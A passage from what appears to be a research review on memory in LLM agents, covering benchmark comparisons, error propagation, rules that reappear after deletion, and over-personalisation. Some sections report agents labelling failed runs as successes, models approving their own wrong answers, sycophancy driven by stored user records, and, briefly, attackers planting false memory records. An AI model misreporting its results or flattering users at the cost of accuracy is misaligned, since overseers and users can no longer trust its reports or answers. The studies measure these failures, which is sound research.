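| ToolSandbox | 63.3 | 70.4 | 64.7 | 67.0 |

On τ²-Bench, replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.1 added 48 points, while adding memory to GPT-4.1 added 15. On ToolSandbox, the new model added 1.4 points and memory added 7.1. Whether the model or memory matters more depends on the task, so "often" in Du's claim may be defensible, but there is no general rule. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because GPT-5.1 differs from GPT-4.1 in many ways besides how long it reasons.

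Li and colleagues conclude that weaker models benefit more from memory, but this depends on how one measures the benefit. On τ²-Bench, H-EPM raised the small model Qwen3-8B's score from 20.1% to 30.9%, a relative increase of 54%, compared with 9% for GPT-5.1. The gains were much closer in percentage points, at 10.8 and 7.9. GPT-5.1 gained more in reducing failures, as its failure rate halved from 15.8% to 7.9% while Qwen3-8B's fell by only about a seventh. The relative drop in failures may be the most relevant measure for a company whose staff have to deal with every failed request.

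### Memory beside planning and tool guidance

H-EPM also gives the agent a tool for summarising the current situation, which could help even with no stored memories. Li and colleagues therefore tested the tool without any memory, and each kind of memory separately, using GPT-4.1 as the base model.

| Version | τ²-Bench | τ-Bench | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.8 | 65.8 | 63.3 |
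| Summarising tool, no memory | 43.0 | 66.7 | 64.7 |
| Situation summaries from past tasks | 47.2 | 68.4 | 66.3 |
| Tool sequences from past tasks | 46.5 | 67.8 | 67.4 |
| Complete H-EPM | 51.2 | 71.0 | 70.4 |

On τ²-Bench, the summarising tool alone accounted for 7.2 of the 15.4 points gained. Comparing only the base model with the complete system would therefore make memory's contribution look nearly twice as large as it was. On the other two benchmarks, the tool accounted for a fifth of the gain or less.

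Past situations and past tool sequences were about equally valuable. On τ²-Bench, adding past situations to the summarising tool gained 4.2 points, adding past tool sequences gained 3.5, and adding both gained 8.2, close to the sum of the separate gains. On the other two benchmarks, the combined gain exceeded the sum slightly, by about 1.5 points.

The form of the guidance also mattered. When Li and colleagues gave the agent the three most similar past experiences instead of a single suggestion at each step, results fell below the memory-free baseline in six of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. For GPT-4.1 on ToolSandbox, the score dropped from 63.3 to 52.6. A single suggestion is easier to apply than the log of a task that only partly resembles the current one.

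*LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested memory in an agent that improves computer programs. A typical task is to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The agent writes a program, receives a score and tries again. It keeps a complete, searchable log of its attempts and a short page of notes that it rewrites each time.

The table shows average scores on nine tasks after 30 attempts. A score of 1 would mean a version matched the best result on every task.

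| Version | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and searchable log | 0.998 | $0.140 |
| Log only | 0.979 | $0.143 |
| Full history in the prompt | 0.949 | $0.315 |
| Notes and the best past attempt | 0.941 | $0.150 |
| Notes only | 0.906 | $0.148 |
| No memory, independent attempts | 0.873 | $0.118 |

This is one of the better-controlled comparisons, because the memory-free agent also had 30 attempts and cost nearly as much. Removing the log lowered the score by 0.092, while removing the notes lowered it by 0.019. These losses total slightly less than the full gain of 0.125, so the benefits of the notes and the log partly overlapped. The calculation is approximate because the versions with notes or a log always saw the latest attempt, whereas the memory-free agent did not.

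The average loss from removing the log varied widely between tasks. Without the log, the agent got stuck at about two thirds of the best score on a geometry problem and on a delivery-routing problem, and these two tasks account for more than three quarters of the average loss. In a longer run on the geometry problem, 43 attempts in a row failed to improve on attempt 33. The agent then retrieved the program from attempt 33, changed its search method and set a new record. From its notes alone, the agent would have known that attempt 33 was good, but it would not have had the code.

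Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) introduced M-Plan, which combines memory with more explicit planning. Before a task, it retrieves two successful cases and one failed case, then writes a list of milestones and some advice. During the task, it gives a hint when the agent makes an invalid move or gets stuck. After the task, it cleans up the log before storing it. The table shows the success rate of Qwen3-32B on a set of planning puzzles.

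| Version | Tasks solved | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Complete M-Plan | 52.8% | – |
| No clean-up before storage | 47.8% | 5.0 |
| No written advice | 48.3% | 4.5 |
| No past cases | 42.5% | 10.3 |
| No hints | 41.1% | 11.7 |

Past cases and hints seem about equally important, since the difference between their losses is within the variation between runs. The sum of the losses, 31.5 points, has no useful meaning. Cleaned-up logs can help only if the agent retrieves them later, so the 5.0 points are probably also included in the 10.3. Liu and colleagues didn't report a version with all four components removed, so we can't calculate the interaction.

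An older study, *Lyfe Agents* (Kaiya, Naim and colleagues, 2023), shows how an ablation can leave the role of memory unclear. Its agents had to solve a simulated murder by talking to one another. Success fell sharply when they lost either their running summary of events or the process that condenses and prunes their memories. All versions kept a searchable memory store, so the experiment shows that having one was not enough to solve the case reliably, but it doesn't show how much the store contributed.

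### When past attempts lower success

*Bridging Inference-Time Scaling and Episodic Memory with Action-Centric Graphs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete set of ablations. Its system, GAMER, attempts each task 64 times and keeps the best result. It stores the first 32 attempts and uses them to guide the rest. The prompt can contain the best past attempt in full and separate lists of actions that tended to lead to success and to failure.

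Zheng and colleagues tested all eight combinations on Tool-Query, where the agent answers questions by calling tools, and on SciWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. Each table cell gives the success rate without the full past attempt, followed by the rate with it.

| Other guidance in the prompt | Tool-Query, Qwen2.5-7B | SciWorld, Llama 3.1-8B | SciWorld, Gemma 3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
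| None | 53.3 → 40.0 | 14.4 → 14.4 | 26.7 → 34.4 |
| Actions to avoid | 60.0 → 60.0 | 18.9 → 20.0 | 32.2 → 36.7 |
| Suggested actions | 61.7 → 61.7 | 16.7 → 21.1 | 37.8 → 32.2 |
| Both lists | 60.0 → 61.7 | 22.2 → 24.4 | 34.4 → 37.8 |

The effect of adding a past attempt to the prompt varied too much for a single number to describe. On Tool-Query, adding one lowered success by 13 points when it was the only guidance, but did no harm when the prompt also contained either list. On SciWorld with Gemma, the effect ranged from a gain of 7.8 points to a loss of 5.6.

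The Tool-Query percentages are consistent with a test of 60 tasks, so the large drop is eight tasks and the smallest differences are one task. Zheng and colleagues did not test what caused the drop. Their prompt tells the agent to start by mimicking the best past attempt, which may have kept it on a poor approach and made its attempts less varied, a disadvantage when only the best of many attempts counts.

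The same paper includes a strong baseline, an agent without memory that makes all 64 attempts independently. Across four benchmarks and four base models, this agent succeeded on an average of 26.2% of tasks and GAMER on 31.6%. Of six other memory methods, only A-Mem beat the baseline, with 29.1%. GAMER used about 21% more tokens than the baseline in the tests that measured token use, so some of its gain may come from the extra computation.

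Results also varied by benchmark. A memory modelled on Voyager's raised success on household tasks from 26.3% to 36.8%, but lowered it on SciWorld from 21.7% to 8.9%. ReasoningBank, which stores general lessons from past tasks, did worst overall at 12.6%, but in the H-EPM tests it improved on the base model in 11 of 15 cases. Both teams tested ReasoningBank as a competitor to their own system, and differences in set-up and tuning could explain much of the gap.

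GAMER's eight combinations differ in how they present the same past attempts, but not in reasoning or the available tools. None of the other studies described here varies memory, reasoning and tools independently either. A full test would need at least eight versions of one agent, covering every combination of the three, all with the same token budget. It would have to compare a basic set of tools with a better one, because an agent can't buy a television without any tools.

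Such a test would also need many runs. In the invented example, memory adds 10 tasks without reasoning and 25 with it. The average effect is half the sum of these numbers, and the interaction is the difference between them. If every version has the same number of runs and equally variable results, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effect therefore takes four times as many runs.

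## How agents copy their own past actions, including mistakes

When a retrieved record shows how an agent handled a similar task, the base model tends to produce a similar output. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, call this experience following. In the running example, an assistant that retrieves the repair of 6 May is more likely to pin the old library version again.

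Experience following happens because a language model continues the text in its prompt, and a worked example there makes a similar continuation more probable. This isn't learning in the usual sense, because the model's weights don't change. If the program removes the record, the model goes back to behaving as it did before. The example doesn't have to be correct, so a bad repair can shape the next one just as much as a good repair can.

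### Four rules for adding records

Xiong and colleagues tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini as the base model. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records. AgentDriver plans a car's path for the next few seconds, and CIC-IoT Agent sorts network traffic into 34 types, nearly all of them attacks. Each agent started with 100 or 180 stored examples and was given 1,200 to 2,392 tasks.

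After each task, the program followed one of four rules: add nothing to memory, add every output, add only outputs that a language model approved, or add only outputs that matched the true answer. The last rule stands in for a careful human reviewer. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| Rule | Health records | Driving | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed store | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
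| Add everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Model as filter | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Check against the true answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Checking against the true answer worked best for all three agents and more than doubled accuracy on health records. Adding everything was worse than adding nothing for health records and driving. For network intrusion, the two differed by only three tasks out of 1,200.

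The model filter had mixed results. On the health-records task, it kept the runs that the agent had declared finished. It added 1,781 runs to the store, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than half of the added runs must have been wrong. Accuracy still rose well above that of the fixed store, perhaps because code that executes shows how to query the database even if its answer is wrong. On the driving task, the filter did worse than never adding anything.

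To show that the agents were following their records, Xiong and colleagues measured how closely each new task resembled the retrieved one and how closely the two outputs resembled each other. The running averages of both similarities rose together for all three agents. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so the outputs would resemble each other even if the agent ignored the record. Experiments that change the record but keep the task the same are more convincing.

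### Error propagation and misaligned replay

Experience following lets one mistake spread. If a retrieved record contains a wrong output, the agent may repeat it. If the program then stores the new output, the agent can retrieve two wrong records in later tasks instead of one. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation.

They tested it on the driving agent by replacing the stored outputs with the true paths while retrieving the same past tasks. From the beginning, the agent did better with the true paths, so errors in the stored outputs were lowering its success. When the program added everything or used the model filter, the gap widened as the agent completed more tasks, as we would expect if errors were accumulating. With the strict check, the agent started behind the version with true paths but was slightly ahead after about 2,000 tasks, so records don't have to be perfect to be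 good examples.

In another test, Xiong and colleagues added random errors to the driving agent's initial records and prevented it from storing new ones. Its success rate fell sharply within 500 tasks. Since no new mistakes could enter its memory, the agent must have been copying the errors already there.

*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) traced how errors spread through multi-turn conversations. An error can affect later answers through what the agent writes to memory or through the questions that follow from the error. Memory usually contributed more, and repairing it helped more than repairing the questions alone. Attackers can exploit the same weakness by planting false records, but an agent can also fill its memory with errors without being attacked.

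Misaligned replay is a different problem. A stored task resembles the new one, but its output is a poor example to follow, as with the library repair and the time-zone mistake. Xiong and colleagues found records that closely matched new tasks but repeatedly led to outputs unlike the stored ones. Deleting records that had performed poorly over at least five retrievals raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network intrusion. Deletion helped only when the scores were reliable. When a language model did the scoring, the same kind of deletion lowered accuracy on network intrusion from 60.7% to 53.1%.

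In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in real software projects. A coding agent solved older tasks from a project, stored what it had done in one of five memory systems, and then attempted a newer task. On 133 tasks that the agent had usually failed without memory, it succeeded in 35.3% of new runs without memory. The table shows how memory changed this rate, averaged over the five systems.

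| Stored history | Gained by memory | Lost by memory | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related tasks only | 11.7 | 7.1 | 39.9% |
| Related and unrelated tasks | 11.5 | 8.0 | 38.8% |

Memory therefore helped overall, but losses cancelled more than half of the gains. Adding unrelated tasks to the history hardly reduced the gains and somewhat increased the losses. On 50 tasks that the agent usually solved anyway, the mixed history lowered success from 94.0% to 93.5%.

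Some of these losses are ordinary variation between runs, so Chen and colleagues also read the logs of failed attempts at 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. In 115 cases, out of about 3,400 runs, memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision or edit. Most often, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong part of the program, sometimes after it had already found the right file. In other cases, the old solution depended on assumptions that didn't hold for the new task, or the agent changed more than the task needed. Less often, the agent continued with the old solution despite evidence against it. The study used only one agent and one base model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

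An agent may still need to adapt when its memory contains only successes. Wu and Hu (2025), in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, built an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II that retrieves moves from five winning games. When it could only replay those moves, it won 60.0% of its games against a medium-strength opponent and 17.5% against a harder one. When it could also work out new moves, it won 67.5% and 30.0%, differences of only three and five games out of 40. The winning games came from a rule-based player, so this is evidence about copying in general, not about an agent copying itself.

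### Agents that grade their own runs

Outside benchmarks, there is often no correct answer to check a run against, so many systems ask a language model whether the run succeeded. In ReasoningBank, as *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) describes it, the agent's own model reads the log of a run, decides whether it succeeded, and writes a lesson based on that verdict. If the verdict is wrong, the agent can store a failed method as one to repeat.

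Models often mark their own wrong answers as correct. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions and grade themselves without seeing the correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. These figures don't show which model grades itself best, because the method for establishing the correct answers differed somewhat between models.

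Asadolahi and colleagues also give a simple model of what happens when wrong records lead to further errors:

e = e₀ + κp

p′ = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s)

p is the share of trusted records that are wrong, and e is the agent's error rate. e₀ is the error rate when no records are wrong, and κ measures how steeply e rises with p. The grader approves a share ℓ of wrong outputs and a share s of correct ones. The second equation gives p′, the share of newly approved records that are wrong. As new records come in, p moves towards p′ until the two are equal.

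The table shows where the store settles if e₀ is 30%. It uses κ = 0.38, which Asadolahi and colleagues measured on an agent that writes database queries. For self-grading, ℓ is 41%, the figure for GPT-5.4, and s is 90%, which is an invented figure.

| Rule | Wrong outputs approved (ℓ) | Correct outputs approved (s) | Trusted records that are wrong | Agent's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check against the true answer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
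| Self-grading | 41% | 90% | 22% | 38% |
| Add everything | 100% | 100% | 48% | 48% |

With self-grading but no copying (κ = 0), 16% of trusted records would be wrong. Copying raises this to 22%, where it stays. If the agent followed its records more strongly (κ = 0.7) and added everything to the store, every trusted record would eventually be wrong.

Self-graded memory can still improve accuracy. On BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, the agent was right 52.4% of the time without memory and 54.0% with self-graded memory. Accuracy rose to 56.9% when the program stopped relying on records that a separate check had flagged as probably wrong. That check did not use the correct answers.

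A grader with access to outside evidence was more useful than a stronger grader. In the factual test, the correlation between Haiku's grades and the truth was 0.22. Regrading the answers with GPT-5.4 raised it only to 0.32, partly because GPT-5.4 tended to make the same mistakes. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81. A coding agent can get similar evidence by running the tests.

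Agents that label their own attempts can record failures as successes. In *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026), language models controlled a robot in a simulated household. The robot first had to put a mug, a box and a cube into a cupboard, and then swap the mug and the cube. At the end of each task, the model wrote a report for the memory store, including whether it believed it had succeeded. DeepSeek V3.1 reported success every time, although it failed about 75 of its 306 swaps. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also reported some failures as successes, while Claude 4 Sonnet never failed.

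Memory had no clear effect on the robot's success. With up to three past runs stored, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek did slightly better, while Qwen3 Coder did slightly better on the cupboard task but slightly worse on the swap. Shaji and colleagues suggest that wrongly labelled runs were responsible, but they did not test this by correcting the labels. DeepSeek's results are some evidence against this explanation, since it had the least reliable labels and still improved a little. On average, the models took fewer actions with memory, which makes sense because every object started in the same place each time.

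Even a correctly judged attempt can leave a record that misleads the agent later. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that had to find the user's software projects with more than 100 stars, where the correct answer was "N/A". The program stored a lesson to return "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. The agent then retrieved this lesson in three related tasks and answered "N/A" to all of them in all eight attempts, although each task had projects to report. The lesson was correct as written, but the agent copied its answer without searching.

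In a later version, the developers hid the reference answer from the model that wrote the lessons and had the program exclude lucky successes. The new lesson explained how to sort the projects by stars and check the numbers, and the agent solved the same three tasks in every attempt. Because the developers made both changes at once, the result doesn't show which one mattered.

*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes a similar case in which an agent used its whole budget on an exhaustive search and then stored the search as a successful strategy. A program that checks only the final result doesn't identify which steps in the run are worth copying.

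### Rules that return after deletion

Many systems also turn past runs into general rules, and deleting a bad rule may not stop it from coming back. Suppose the assistant stores the rule "If a date parser fails, pin the older library version". It follows the rule in several repairs and stores the logs. A developer then deletes the rule but leaves the logs. When the assistant next looks for patterns in the logs, it finds several repairs that pinned the library and writes the same rule again.

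Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. It differs from error propagation because the agent doesn't need to retrieve the original mistake. Their proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores past runs and their outcomes but no rules. For each new task, it either shows the model similar runs or writes guidance from them, such as a plan based on successes or a warning based on failures. It chooses between these options by how well each has worked on similar tasks, and discards any guidance after the task.

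Wang and colleagues compared four kinds of memory using three base models and three text-based benchmarks: household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and science experiments (ScienceWorld). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks. The table shows each agent's success rate on separate test tasks after the last round, when the memory store no longer changed.

| Memory | Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | Average of all nine settings |
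|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 9.4 | 44.2 | 40.6 |
| Stored runs | 41.6 | 20.0 | 51.7 | 53.5 |
| Stored rules | 42.7 | 18.9 | 46.7 | 49.0 |
| Both | 33.3 | 7.2 | 56.3 | 49.3 |
| Temporary guidance | 54.7 | 30.6 | 54.1 | 59.9 |

With Llama on ALFWorld, storing both runs and rules was worse than storing either alone, and on ScienceWorld, storing both was worse than using no memory. With Gemma on ScienceWorld, storing both did best, but it led temporary guidance by only 2.2 points, or about one of the 60 test tasks, and the results for temporary guidance varied by 6.3 points between runs.

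Bad rules may not explain all of Llama's losses. On ScienceWorld, it averaged 1.2 model calls per task when given both kinds of memory and 5.3 when given stored runs alone. The agent seems to have stopped almost immediately in many tasks. A confusing prompt could cause that even if every rule in it were correct.

A more direct comparison used the same kind of guidance but either discarded it or kept it for later tasks. Keeping it lowered success in all four settings:

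| Base model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0 | 47.3 |

This is good evidence that storing guidance did harm in these settings, but not that copying past mistakes caused the harm. The harm could also have come from the agent retrieving old guidance directly and applying it to tasks it didn't fit. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that lessons written from single episodes often helped on similar tasks but did harm on tasks that only looked similar, especially when the lessons were broad.

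To check whether harmful rules lead to new harmful rules, Wang and colleagues recorded which stored rules were in the prompt during each run and which new rules came from that run. They flagged a rule as harmful if success was at least five points lower in tasks that retrieved it than in tasks that did not. In most of the six settings, new rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, with a largest difference of 55 points. But difficult tasks could produce the same pattern, because rules created during difficult tasks and retrieved for them again will tend to appear alongside failures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence doesn't establish a causal effect.

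One experiment measured the immediate effect of wrong rules on 30 tasks that involve using apps. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% of the tasks with no rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with wrong ones. Compared with no rules, correct rules gained about five tasks and wrong rules lost about one. Wrong rules did little direct harm to this model, so the main question is how often they take the place of correct ones.

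Checking rules before storing them had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 reviewed each new rule on WebShop, success with stored rules rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. Apparently, a rule that passes review can still be worse than guidance written for the current task.

Under Anti-Persistence, a mistake can still reappear in later guidance, because temporary guidance affects what the agent does and the program stores the resulting run. The method also relied on the benchmarks to determine whether each practice task had succeeded. If the agent graded its own tasks, the method could store failures as successes and base its plans on them.

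### Do stronger models resist bad records?

Most of the experiments above used small or older models, and some evidence suggests that stronger models may be better at noticing and ignoring bad examples. In one test in *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters relied on a wrong remembered value 31% of the time. This fell to 6% with 1.7 billion parameters and 1% with 4 billion, then rose slightly to 3% with 8 billion. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, keeping old guidance lowered Qwen3-Coder-Next's score by 3 to 7 points, compared with 12 to 28 for the generally weaker Llama-4-Scout.

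Xiong and colleagues found the same link between similar tasks and similar outputs when they repeated the driving test with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that after GPT-5.4, a newer model, condensed correct solutions into general lessons, it failed 54% of a set of visual reasoning puzzles that it had previously solved without memory. Because the original solutions were correct, the errors must have entered when the model wrote or updated the lessons. Keeping the original solutions worked about as well as the methods that condensed them, or better.

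Strong models are also less likely to act on a bad record when they have a safe alternative. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) gave models a memory that had lost its original source and led to a wrong value. When the models had a safe option, such as passing the case on, the frontier models took the wrong action at most 7% of the time. GPT-4o-mini and the open models, including one with 70 billion parameters, still took it 78% to 96% of the time. Without the safe option, three of the four frontier models also made the error, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused. Developers can therefore reduce the harm from bad records by letting the agent decline or ask for help.

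A strong model's own notes can be riskier than the history they summarise. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), GPT-5.6 wrote notes after sessions in which a user had told it to "prioritize speed here". In all four comparisons, these notes raised its rate of unsafe actions in later tasks, from 18% to 30% in one and from 7% to 29% in another. When it was given transcripts of the same sessions instead, the rate stayed close to its level without memory. GPT-5.6 limited only 22% of these notes to the original task, though this was more than the 6% for the Claude models in the same study.

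## How a user's history changes the answers that user gets

Like records of past tasks, records about a user influence what the model writes. They can change the agent's advice, tone or even its answer to a factual question. People want some of these changes from an assistant with memory, but others make the answer worse.

### Personalisation, over-personalisation and sycophancy

Personalisation means using records about a user when leaving them out would make the answer worse for that user. If the answer would be at least as good without the records, using them is over-personalisation. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement, and it can happen without any records.

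Suppose the user in the running example also asks why the sky is blue, and later asks for frank criticism of her plan to open a vegan café. The plan leaves out the rent.

| Request | Answer | Personalisation | Over-personalisation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to cook | Suggests a dish without meat or dairy | Yes | No | No |
| Why the sky is blue | Explains it correctly, then brings up her commute and her trip to Lisbon | No | Yes | No |
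| Criticise the plan | Has no records, praises the plan and ignores the rent | No | No | Yes |
| Criticise the plan | Points out the missing rent and warns that she may soon have no salary to cover it | Yes | No | No |
| Criticise the plan | Praises the plan because she is anxious about her contract | No | Yes | Yes |

The last two answers use the same record about her contract. It helps when it reveals a risk and harms when it becomes a reason to hold back criticism, so a developer can't sort records into safe and harmful ones in advance. Sorting by topic fails too, because a record about a nut allergy matters when a user asks for a macaron recipe. Some cases also depend on the user's taste. If she asked why a moving bicycle stays upright, she might like an explanation that mentions her commute, while another user would find it intrusive.

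### What an agent gains from knowing its user

PersonaMem is a benchmark that tests whether an assistant can use long histories in which a person's preferences change. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to compare their system, QUMem, with three others. QUMem divides a history wherever the user moves on to something new, then stores facts, preferences and general insights about the user separately. When a request arrives, one model call works out what the agent needs to know about the user, a second plans the searches, and a third infers the user's current situation from the results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with GPT-4o-mini as the base model.

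| Task | A-Mem | Zep | Mem0 | QUMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall facts the user shared | 53.4 | 52.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 |
| Recommend something that fits the user's preferences | 41.4 | 48.3 | 55.7 | 67.0 |
| Apply known preferences to a new situation | 26.0 | 29.0 | 42.5 | 59.3 |
| Suggest new ideas | 29.0 | 28.7 | 29.3 | 35.9 |
| All tasks | 42.4 | 43.3 | 53.0 | 61.0 |

QUMem's largest lead over Mem0 was in new situations, where repeating a stored fact is not enough. All four systems did badly at suggesting new ideas. QUMem's overall score fell from 66.4% with histories of 32,000 tokens to 56.2% with a million. The comparison has no memory-free baseline, so it doesn't show the full value of a history. The base model mattered about as much as the memory system. With histories of 128,000 tokens, replacing Mem0 with QUMem added 8 points, while keeping Mem0 and replacing GPT-4o-mini with Gemini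 3.5 Flash added 10.

For *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students. They asked models to predict when a person was about to ask an AI system for help and what kind of help the person would want. In the baseline, models saw only the previous five minutes of activity. Other models also received older history, either as retrieved excerpts or as a graph summarising the person's habits.

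| Long-term history | Correct about when | Correct about what kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 31.2% |
| Retrieved excerpts | 55.0% | 33.2% |
| Graph of habits | 60.1% | 39.6% |

The paper's precision and recall figures imply that help was needed in about half of the test cases, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Retrieved excerpts therefore added little to a weak result, while the graph improved it more clearly. On LoCoMo, where the questions are about particular details, raw text did better than summaries. A few excerpts may not reveal a habit, because it is spread over many occasions.

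Some requests can't be carried out reliably without the user's history. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) introduced MEMENTO, a test in which a simulated household robot first receives a complete instruction and later a vague one with the same goal, such as putting the user's favourite mug on the table. Similar objects are nearby, so the robot has to remember which mug is the favourite. The right record was always among the five retrieved, so the test measures how well the robot uses the record once it is retrieved. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

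| Base model | Complete instruction | Needs one record | Needs two records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 85.1 | 63.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 63.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 91.0 | 67.2 | 36.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90.0 | 66.7 | 8.3 |

The models did nearly as well as before when they had to remember what an object meant to the user. They did much worse with routines, such as the set of objects that make up the user's home office. Sometimes they relied on common sense instead of the record. For an "afternoon refresh setup", one agent guessed a jug and a cup and happened to be right. Retrieving more records lowered performance. The scores for two records are consistent with a sample of only 36 tasks. All of these models date from 2024, so current agents may do considerably better.

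### OP-Bench

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, tested the opposite problem with 1,700 questions based on the histories of 20 speakers in LoCoMo. The questions cover three categories:

- **Irrelevance** (418 questions): the request has nothing to do with the user's history, or only appears to. One example asks a keen cook's assistant to explain the difference between HTTP and HTTPS.
- **Repetition** (882 questions): the user asks several different questions about one interest, and the agent should not give nearly the same answer each time.
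- **Sycophancy** (400 questions): the user states a false fact, refers to an event that isn't in the history, or wants support in a moral dispute.

Hu and colleagues count sycophancy as a form of over-personalisation, so their average includes both. They combined six base models with four memory systems and a memory-free baseline. The table shows the scores for GPT-4o-mini, and higher scores mean fewer problems.

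| Test | No memory | Basic retrieval | Mem0 | MemU | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant history | 99.9 | 77.6 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 42.7 |
| Apparently relevant history | 99.6 | 59.0 | 46.2 | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| Repetition | 71.9 | 63.3 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 54.7 |
| False facts | 81.0 | 38.6 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 39.2 |
| Moral disputes | 83.4 | 43.4 | 51.0 | 47.6 | 44.4 |
| False memories | 68.5 | 26.8 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
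| Average | 83.1 | 56.0 | 46.3 | 40.5 | 41.9 |

Across all the combinations, adding memory lowered the average score by between 26.2% and 61.1% of its original value. Part of this drop was unavoidable, because an agent without records can't bring them up and so gets a near-perfect score for irrelevance by default. The repetition score, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between answers, also penalises some good personalisation, such as remembering that a user is vegan and giving similar advice about several dinners.

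All four systems made GPT-4o-mini worse at rejecting false facts and false memories. These results are harder to excuse, because an agent with a record of what happened should be better able to reject an invented event.

Good recall did not prevent these problems. MemOS answered 78% of ordinary LoCoMo questions correctly, the best of the four, but had one of the lowest scores on OP-Bench. Mem0 answered only 6% correctly, far below its results in other studies, yet still lowered the OP-Bench average by 44%, so a memory system can distort answers even when it recalls few facts correctly.

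Hu and colleagues looked for causes in both retrieval and the base model. The memory systems returned many records even for requests unrelated to the stored history. Most of these records had low similarity scores, so setting a minimum score would remove many of them, but it would not help with history that appears relevant, for which MemU's average similarity was around 80%.

They also measured attention, the set of weights a language model uses to combine information from earlier tokens. The records received more than twice as much attention as the user's request, after adjusting for length. This is consistent with the records crowding out the request but doesn't prove it, because a token can receive a lot of attention without changing the answer much.

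### Leakage and sycophancy in 18 models

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested newer models and measured the two problems separately. In the first, which they call cross-domain leakage, a record from one part of the user's life inappropriately influences an answer about another. The benchmark has 200 samples for leakage, 200 for sycophancy and 100 in which the model should use its memory. Each prompt included all the user's records, ten on average, with no retrieval step. The table shows failure rates for four of the 18 models tested.

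| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use helpful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100.0% | 4.0% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

GPT-5.2 leaked least but missed helpful records about ten times as often as Claude Opus 4.5. A low leakage rate can partly reflect a tendency to ignore memory, as it did for GPT-4o. But misusing records and neglecting them were only weakly linked across the 18 models, so a model can keep both rates low. Neither larger size nor a reasoning mode reliably reduced failures.

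These rates don't estimate how often people encounter the problem, because Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find combinations of records and requests that made models fail. They also counted a sample as failed if any of three answers was bad. Under this rule, a model that gave sycophantic answers 60% of the time would fail 94% of the samples if its attempts were independent. When they replaced each sample's records with those from other samples, leakage fell to between a half and a twelfth of its previous level, so most failures depended on the particular records chosen.

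### Factual accuracy

A user's beliefs and preferences can also change answers to questions that have nothing to do with the user. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed a misleading remark in each user's history and later asked a neutral factual question. For example, the user might have talked fondly about a city that is not its country's capital. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% of such questions correctly without memory, 61.7% with the full conversation, and 56.3% to 63.4% with seven memory systems. The share of answers following the remark rose from 18.7% without memory to at least 32% with any of these systems. The smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 49.1% correct to between 26% and 36%.

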